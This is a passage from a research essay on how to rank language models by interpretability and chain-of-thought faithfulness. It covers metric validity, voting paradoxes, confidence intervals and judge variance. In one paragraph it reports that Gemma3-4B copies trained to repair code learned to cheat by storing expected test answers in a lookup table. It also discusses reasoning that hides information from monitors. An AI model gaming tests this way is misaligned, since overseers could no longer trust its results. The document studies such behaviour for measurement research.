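Improvements on one metric usually carried over to the others, which suggests that the metrics have something in common. Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the training target because they think its gains carry over more consistently. The evidence for this is weak, since gains carried over 85% of the time with unlearning (47 of 55) and 83% otherwise (40 of 48). They also left out one training run on LogiQA in which four of the five other scores fell. Including it lowers the rate for unlearning to 80% (48 of 60).

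The clearest conflict is between the adding-mistakes and paraphrasing metrics. When Sun and colleagues trained models to score well on adding mistakes, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. A plausible reason is that a model scores well on adding mistakes by changing its answer when the reasoning changes, and on paraphrasing by keeping its answer when only the wording changes. A faithful model should do both, but training it to respond to changes in reasoning may also make it respond to changes in wording. The conflict also depends on the questions, since the paraphrasing score fell in all six cases on OpenBookQA but in only two of six on LogiQA.

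If training a model to score higher on one metric doesn't raise its score on another, that doesn't prove the metrics measure different properties, because training may have exploited a quirk of the first metric. A rise in both scores is also ambiguous, because more accurate models may score higher on several metrics without being more faithful. Accuracy rose in every training run on OpenBookQA, by 6 to 8 points on average.

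Other comparisons show weaker connections. Zaman and Srivastava ran two other tests on reasoning that had failed the hint test. Compared with the Llama models, gemma-3-4b-it generally did better when they replaced the reasoning with dots and worse when they made the model unlearn individual steps. The results differed partly because one Llama model often wrote empty or broken reasoning, which they excluded from the dots test.

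Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the internal features active when five models answered directly with those active after the models had reasoned. They then removed the shared features and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median fall, when chance would give 50%. The size of the fall also varied by layer. A high overlap score is therefore poor evidence that the shared features matter to the answer.

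### Pairs of models with a known order

Agreement between metrics with different weaknesses is some evidence of construct validity, but several metrics can share a flaw. Researchers can test a metric more directly on pairs of models whose order they know from another source, because they can check whether the metric gets the order right. This also tests whether the metric can compare models, which a ranking requires and diagnosticity does not test.

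*Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses such a pair, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Jia, Benton and Easley ran a hint test on both models, using science questions and four language models as judges. Qwen's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%, so a good metric should rank Qwen first.

They then calculated metrics that do not use these judgements. One measures how uncertain a separate model is about the answer after reading only the reasoning. Two others use gradients to compare how strongly the answer depends on the question and on the reasoning. These three ranked Qwen first. Another metric, KL-Nec, measures how much a model's answer probabilities change when it cannot access its own reasoning. It should be higher for the more faithful model, but it was higher for DeepSeek.

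The difference between the two models was statistically significant on every metric, including the one that ranked them in the wrong order. A significance test shows that a metric responds to some difference between the models, but only a ranking established independently of the metrics can show whether a higher score means more transparency.

However, the outside order is only as reliable as the hint test. Qwen may report hints more honestly and still depend less on its written reasoning, in which case KL-Nec's ranking could be correct for dependence. The two models also differ in size and training, so the other metrics may have ranked Qwen first for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. A metric that ordered models at random would have a 1 in 2 chance of ordering one pair correctly, but only a 1 in 32 chance of ordering five independent pairs correctly.

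Comparing versions of one model is a better way to test a metric. In another experiment, Jia, Benton and Easley trained copies of Gemma3-4B to repair code, using methods that differed only in how they updated the weights. All the copies learned to cheat by copying the expected test answers into a lookup table. Three of the methods made the table appear in the reasoning much more often than ordinary training did, while a fourth had almost no effect. The gradient metric for dependence on the question separated the three successful methods from the fourth and from ordinary training. This is stronger evidence for the metric because the copies share an architecture and training data, and a simple program can check whether the reasoning contains the table.

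Researchers can also build faults into a model deliberately. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained faulty versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think on three tasks. One version writes its reasoning in a code, another writes reasoning about an unrelated task, and a third sees the answer before it starts to reason. They trained a comparison version on ordinary, verified reasoning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a definitive test of healthy reasoning, so ranking the comparison version above the faulty ones assumes that its training did no harm.

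Their metrics distinguished the faults, but passing a test on versions of one model does not make a metric suitable for ranking different models. Their measure of whether reasoning is necessary is

(log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*),

where *p* is the answer's probability with the reasoning and *q* its probability without it. If the probability falls from 99% to 98%, the score is 0.34. If it falls from 50% to 40%, the score is only 0.14. A very confident model could therefore look more dependent on its reasoning than a less confident one whose answers change much more.

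Pairs like these are still rare for large language models, and most involve deliberately inserted faults. A metric could detect such faults but miss the subtler differences between two commercial models. It would still be sensible to drop any metric that repeatedly gets even these pairs wrong.

### Three models, three metrics and no winner

Suppose three metrics have passed such tests and measure different kinds of transparency. Here are invented scores for three models:

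| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Monitorability (g-mean²) | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Share of outputs that people predict correctly | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

One way to combine the metrics is to compare two models at a time and favor the one that does better on most metrics. A beats B on comprehensiveness and prediction, B beats C on comprehensiveness and monitorability, and C beats A on monitorability and prediction. Each model loses to another on two of the three metrics, so there is no overall winner.

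Such cycles also occur in real benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM, a benchmark suite that records accuracy, running time and answer length. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. The researchers searched through sets of three metrics and found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

Averaging the scores always produces an order, but the order depends on the units. Some researchers report g-mean, the square root of g-mean², which ranks models identically on monitorability. Using it here changes the averages as follows:

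| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with g-mean² | 0.610 | 0.637 | 0.613 |
| Average with g-mean | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.683 |

B ranks first and A last in the upper row, and the lower row reverses the whole order, although the models haven't changed.

Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids this problem, but adding a model to the comparison can then reverse the order of two others. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a comparison of 15 models on world history, Claude-3-Opus fell from above GPT-3.5 to below it, although neither model's scores had changed. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

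A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 explains why no clever voting rule can solve all of this. It covers rules that turn any possible set of rankings of three or more models into one consistent ranking. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If every metric puts A above B, the combined ranking does too.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the metrics order those two models.
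- No single metric always decides the result.

The theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, but real metrics may not produce every possible set. Gordienko and colleagues show that voting works if the models can be placed in a line so that each metric scores one model highest and the scores fall with distance from it on either side. In HELM, this held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. Researchers could run the same check on interpretability metrics before combining them.

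### Leaving some pairs unranked

Another option is to leave some pairs of models unranked. In a partial order, model A ranks above model B only if A is at least as good on every relevant metric and better on at least one. This rule cannot produce a cycle, and rescaling a metric or adding another model doesn't change how A and B compare. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that benchmarks of optimisation algorithms usually aim for a complete order despite Arrow's theorem.

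The cost is that many pairs stay unranked. In the invented example, every pair does. Sun and colleagues' results for Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA give a real case, with the original model and four versions that they trained to prefer reasoning with high scores on one metric:

| Version | Cutting short | Adding mistakes | Dots | Paraphrasing (best near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1208 | 0.0966 | 0.1549 | −0.0222 |
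| Trained on cutting short | 0.1478 | 0.1222 | 0.1538 | −0.0043 |
| Trained on adding mistakes | 0.1186 | 0.1911 | 0.1628 | −0.0383 |
| Trained on dots | 0.1674 | 0.1384 | 0.1786 | −0.0107 |
| Trained on paraphrasing | 0.1495 | 0.0971 | 0.1752 | −0.0122 |

Only three of the ten pairs of models can be ordered. The version trained on dots ranks above the one trained on paraphrasing, and both rank above the original. If the four metrics were unrelated, we would expect about one pair in eight to have an order, and with ten unrelated metrics, about one in 500. Adding a metric can easily remove an order, so a developer who dislikes a result could look for one more metric on which its model wins. Researchers should therefore choose the relevant metrics before they see the scores.

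The version trained on cutting short beats the original on three metrics and loses on dots by 0.0011, well within the margin of error. If such small differences count as ties, it ranks above the original. But this rule can produce cycles again. A might clearly beat B on one metric, B clearly beat C on another and C clearly beat A on a third, with all the other gaps small enough to count as ties. It is safer to leave these pairs unranked until more data can settle their order.

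### When someone has to choose

If a partial order leaves two models unranked, a hospital that needs one of them must still choose, probably with weights that it never states. A weighted index makes the weights public, so others can dispute them. It also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, which a partial order ignores. For example, Sun and colleagues merged the versions trained on cutting short and on dots. The merged model beat the original by 0.256, 0.130 and 0.225 on the first three metrics and was worse by 0.018 on paraphrasing. A partial order leaves this pair unranked, which seems too cautious for many purposes.

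The weights need not be exact. Suppose a company will use one of the three invented models mainly under the supervision of a monitor. If monitorability gets more than about 39% of the weight and the other two metrics share the rest equally, B ranks first with either g-mean² or g-mean. The company then only has to justify giving monitorability more than that share. As long as every weight is positive, the index also preserves every ranking in the partial order.

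The case for an index is weaker when people disagree about whether one metric can make up for another. Liu and colleagues treat sensitivity to paraphrasing as a sign that a model may be hiding information in its choice of words. Someone worried about hidden codes could reasonably reject a model that does even slightly worse on paraphrasing, despite large gains on other metrics, while someone who wants the model's reasoning to affect its answer might accept it. Each could defend an index for their own decision, but it would only show which model suits that purpose, and the two people could choose different models from the same scores.

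## What must a study do before it calls one model more interpretable?

Neither a partial order nor a weighted index can repair bad scores. A study that wants to call one model more interpretable than another could get better scores by taking these steps in order:

1. Before collecting any scores, write down which kind of transparency the claim concerns, who the reader is, what the comparison is for and which metrics will decide it. This keeps researchers from choosing whichever definition suits the results.
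2. Test each metric on pairs of models whose order is already known, and on pairs that ought to tie. Otherwise a measure of confidence or size can pass for a measure of transparency.
3. Compare the models on the same task at similar accuracy and output length, or report how the gap varies with each. Otherwise the gap may only show that one model is more accurate or writes more.
4. Use several explanation methods and tune each of them for each model. A single method may favour the model it happens to suit.
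5. Report the lowest and highest scores each model could get, and the scores of random explanations and of an untrained copy of the model. These show how much of a gap could arise without any difference in the quality of the explanations.
6. Repeat the comparison with other training seeds, datasets and judges, so that a quirk of one trained copy, dataset or judge does not decide the result.
7. Hide some of the tests from developers until they have finished training. This makes it harder to raise a score by training for the test.
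8. Report how uncertain the gap and the ranks are, using statistics that fit the design. This prevents noise from turning into a ranking.

Official guidance on testing language models supports something similar to tuning a method separately for each model. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to grade every model's outputs in the same way but lets them adapt prompts, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model can do. Similarly, LIME settings that suit a model badly reveal little about how interpretable it is. The guidance also asks evaluators to tune on separate data, and suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the test items for the final result. A study with 3,000 sentences would then compare the models on 600 to 900 of them and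 tune on the rest. Each model should get the same amount of tuning, because extra effort on one could create a difference in their scores.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) has a useful design for testing a metric, although it measures changes in models' dispositions, not their transparency. It compares two samples from the same model, which should tie, and includes changes that a working instrument must detect. It also fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as a tie, because failing to find a difference in a small sample does not show that two models are equal. A transparency metric tested on 20 pairs that ought to tie, using the usual 5% threshold, should produce about one false alarm. Four or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

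### Is a gap of five points large enough?

Suppose two models take a hint test with 600 independent cases each, and acknowledge the hint in 75% and 70% of them. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much it would vary if researchers drew new cases, is

√[(0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 600] ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

The gap is 1.94 times its standard error, just below the conventional threshold of 1.96 explained in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below 0 to slightly above 10 points, so the models may not differ at all or may differ by a lot. Even if the true gap is 5 points, a study of this size has only about an even chance of passing the threshold. For an 80% chance, it would need about 1,250 cases per model.

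They can often do better by giving both models the same cases and analysing the results in pairs. Here is one way in which the same two rates could arise from 600 shared questions:

| | B acknowledges the hint | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acknowledges the hint | 390 | 60 | 450 |
| A does not | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 420 | 180 | 600 |

The models behave alike on 510 questions, and only the other 90 separate them. The standard error is now

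√[(0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) / 600] ≈ 0.016,

so the same gap is 3.2 standard errors wide and easily passes. Pairing helps because some questions make acknowledgement likely for both models, and that shared variation cancels out. In a hint test, though, researchers can pair only the questions on which the hint swayed both models.

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the 600 cases were ten rewordings each of 60 questions, they would contain much less information than 600 independent cases. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated questions in related groups and found that the correct standard error of a model's score was about 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that assumes independence. If the paired gap's standard error were 2.1 times as large, the gap would be only 1.5 standard errors.

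### How certain is a model's rank?

Comparing twelve models in pairs takes 66 tests. If all twelve were equally transparent, a 5% significance threshold would produce 3.3 false differences on average. The chance of at least one would be 97% if the tests were independent, but it is somewhat lower because each model appears in eleven of them. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equal models, the chance of at least one false difference was 19%, compared with 26% for independent tests.

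The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair of twelve models takes 66 comparisons, so a gap must be about 3.4 standard errors to count as significant. The paired gap of 3.2 standard errors would fall short of that, though it would be convincing in a study of only two models.

Mandujano Reyes also compared six real language models on 1,497 shared exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three was not significant under another reasonable method, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033. A study should therefore report the p-values and not only which pairs passed.

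Corrected comparisons can also give each model a range of possible ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe the method, which comes down to two counts if rank 1 is the best:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models that are significantly better
worst possible rank = number of models − number that are significantly worse

If two of the other eleven models are significantly better than model A and five are significantly worse, A ranks somewhere from 3 to 7.

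The interval depends on what the researchers count as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted every combination of question and wording separately, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they instead counted each model's average on a subject as one observation, many intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. These intervals were wider because they allow for new subjects, whereas the narrow ones apply only to this exact set of tests. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

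Interpretability studies can easily overstate how many observations they have. Young's 10,276 cases come from five kinds of hint. They are strong evidence about those five, but for a claim about hints in general, the effective sample size is closer to five than to ten thousand. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a method for predicting the range of ranks a model would get on a new task, which is closer to what most readers of a ranking want to know. The method assumes that the new task resembles the old ones.

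In a large sample, even a trivial gap between models can be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin, such as two percentage points, and testing whether the gap is larger than that. For transparency, the margin can be based on the gaps measured between pairs of models that ought to tie.

### Why don't more cases remove the error from the judge?

Young's acknowledgement rates are enough to calculate rough rank intervals, if one treats the cases as independent and corrects for 66 comparisons. OLMo-3.1-32B ranks from 2 to 4 when Claude Sonnet grades the reasoning, and from 8 to 11 under the pipeline. These intervals account for chance in the selection of cases, but not for the choice of grader.

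Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, explains why collecting more cases would not help. In simplified form, the error in comparing models is

error variance = C / cases + J / judges + R / (cases × judges).

C measures how much the models' relative scores vary from case to case, J how much they vary from judge to judge, and R the remaining noise. J is divided only by the number of judges, because a judge who favours model A's style of reasoning will keep favouring it however many cases are added.

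Suppose that in the unpaired example above, changing the judge typically shifts the gap between the models by 4 points. That is modest, since changing Young's grader shifted the gap between Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B by about 40. If we ignore R, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| | 1 judge | 4 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 600 cases per model | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 6,000 cases per model | 4.1 | 2.2 |

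Four judges on 600 cases make 2,400 judgements per model, and they give a smaller error than one judge making 6,000.

Anand estimated these quantities from 350,000 judgements of answer quality. The study measures reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the systems, and a common minimum is 0.8. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, a single judge could not reach that minimum even with unlimited questions. Reliability would reach only 0.60 if the pool of possible judges included some weak and old models, and 0.798 if the pool consisted of six current ones. Three other sets of questions passed 0.8 with the current judges. The judge's effect on reliability therefore depends on the test, and nobody has measured it for most interpretability metrics.

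Asking judges to choose the better of two answers, rather than score each one, raised the limit on reliability to 0.986. It also introduced a bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Researchers should therefore show each pair in both orders. A study of chains of thought could likewise ask which of two texts better explains an answer, though that might reward plausibility over faithfulness.

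A study can use several judges without collecting more judgements. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five language models judged one another on MT-Bench, and three different models came first depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it was the judge, but the full panel ranked it last. The paper proposes rotating the judges so that each one grades an equal share of the answers. With five judgements per question, a single judge picked a different winner from the full panel 51% of the time, compared with 20% for rotating judges. Rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share, so researchers also need to compare the judges' grades with human grades on a sample of cases, as the International Network's guidance recommends.

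### What do existing standards ask for?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) argues that interpretability could help evaluate models if its claims met three scientific standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and under small changes. It should also be predictive, so that people can use it to anticipate where a model will fail.

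In one example, a translation model makes a doctor male in Spanish when the English sentence does not specify the doctor's sex. Researchers find a neuron that controls the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to doctors or to men, and only a response to doctors would suggest that the model infers sex from profession. Both interpretations fit the training data equally well but make different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor, so testing such sentences can decide between them.

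Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which predict using concepts that experts chose | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probing, which tests whether a concept can be read from a network's activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

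By these ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, no method meets all three standards. The protocol addresses two of them. Testing a metric on known pairs gives it a chance to fail, and new seeds, datasets and judges test whether the result is reproducible. The protocol does not require prediction, so a ranking could pass all eight steps without helping anyone foresee a failure.

Lee and colleagues set standards for claims about how a model works, but they set no rules for comparing two models, such as which controls to use or how many cases to test. A researcher could have a falsifiable, reproducible and predictive account of one mechanism in each of two models and still have no basis for calling either model more transparent.

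The closest thing to a standard for comparisons comes from work on sparse autoencoders. Researchers often compare them by having one language model describe each feature and another test how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) varied the details of this procedure and found that they affected the scores more than the autoencoder's design did. For one metric on a small language model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the design for less than 7%. The largest difference between two designs on that metric almost vanished on another metric.

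van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with new random examples before interpreting any difference. At least half of the variation in scores should come from stable differences between features, and the overlap between the highest-scoring features in different runs should be at least twice what chance would produce. They also want researchers to report the texts, the sampling method, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of stability. This covers much of what the protocol asks about repetition. But it tests only whether a score is consistent, and they say explicitly that passing does not make it valid.

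General guidance on AI evaluation agrees with the protocol about planning. The International Network's document recommends that evaluators define their purpose and what they are measuring before they start, check that they have enough test items, consider keeping questions private, and report uncertainty. But it is mainly about what models can do and excludes the interpretation of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers analysing and reporting results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting any kind of evaluation, calls for baselines, tests of how sensitive the results are to the method, and disclosure of any conditions that were not comparable between models. A study could meet that last requirement by reporting that its models differed in accuracy, whereas the protocol would require it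 to match the models on accuracy or show how the gap varies.

Standards written for interpretability cover readers in more detail. The checklist in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) starts with a clear goal and an audience. *Transparent AI* (2025) proposes a six-part report on an interpretable system, including an assessment of the people the system affects. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a card that describes an explanation method and its scores. Two such reports would show a reader how the systems were tested, but would not make the scores comparable.

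### Which steps can researchers afford now?

Writing down the claim and analysing the results properly take very little work. For the analysis, the Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired questions, related groups of questions and comparisons of many models. Random explanations are easy to generate, and researchers can give stored chains of thought to a new judge without running the original models again.

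A university laboratory can run the whole protocol on small classifiers like BERT. Researchers can train several copies with different seeds, include an untrained one, and search for the highest and lowest possible scores. These steps are very expensive for a large language model. Nobody will train a frontier model five times to learn how much its transparency varies with the seed, so a claim about such a model has to be about one particular set of weights. When a developer doesn't release the weights, outsiders can't make an untrained copy or examine the model's internal parts.

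Hidden tests need an organisation that both developers and the public trust. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Outside researchers can contribute datasets and tasks. The programme measures performance, but a similar arrangement could work for a hint test, provided the evaluators can read the model's full reasoning.

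The most important missing data are pairs of commercial language models where one is undisputedly more transparent under a stated definition. Funding alone won't produce these pairs, because researchers first need a trustworthy way to order the models without the metric. Human labels for hint tests are also scarce, but researchers could collect them as soon as they decide whether the labels should record that a model mentions the hint or that its answer depends on it.

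### Rewriting a claim

Chen and Ji's conclusion that their extra layer makes a model more interpretable is broader than their evidence. Their results for BERT on SST-2 support something like this:

On SST-2, ordinary BERT and BERT-VMASK were about equally accurate. Deleting the words that an attribution method ranked highest lowered BERT-VMASK's confidence more, by 11.0 percentage points with LIME and 7.3 with SampleShapley.

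This version names the task, the accuracy, the test and the explanation methods, and it doesn't mention interpretability. Chen and Ji could also make a stronger claim, that these methods rank words more faithfully for BERT-VMASK, if the gap remained after normalisation and a comparison with random deletions. If the gap also appeared across many training runs, they could attribute it to the extra layer and not just to the two trained copies. To say that the layer makes BERT easier to understand, they would need to show that some group of readers can predict or explain BERT-VMASK's decisions better than ordinary BERT's.
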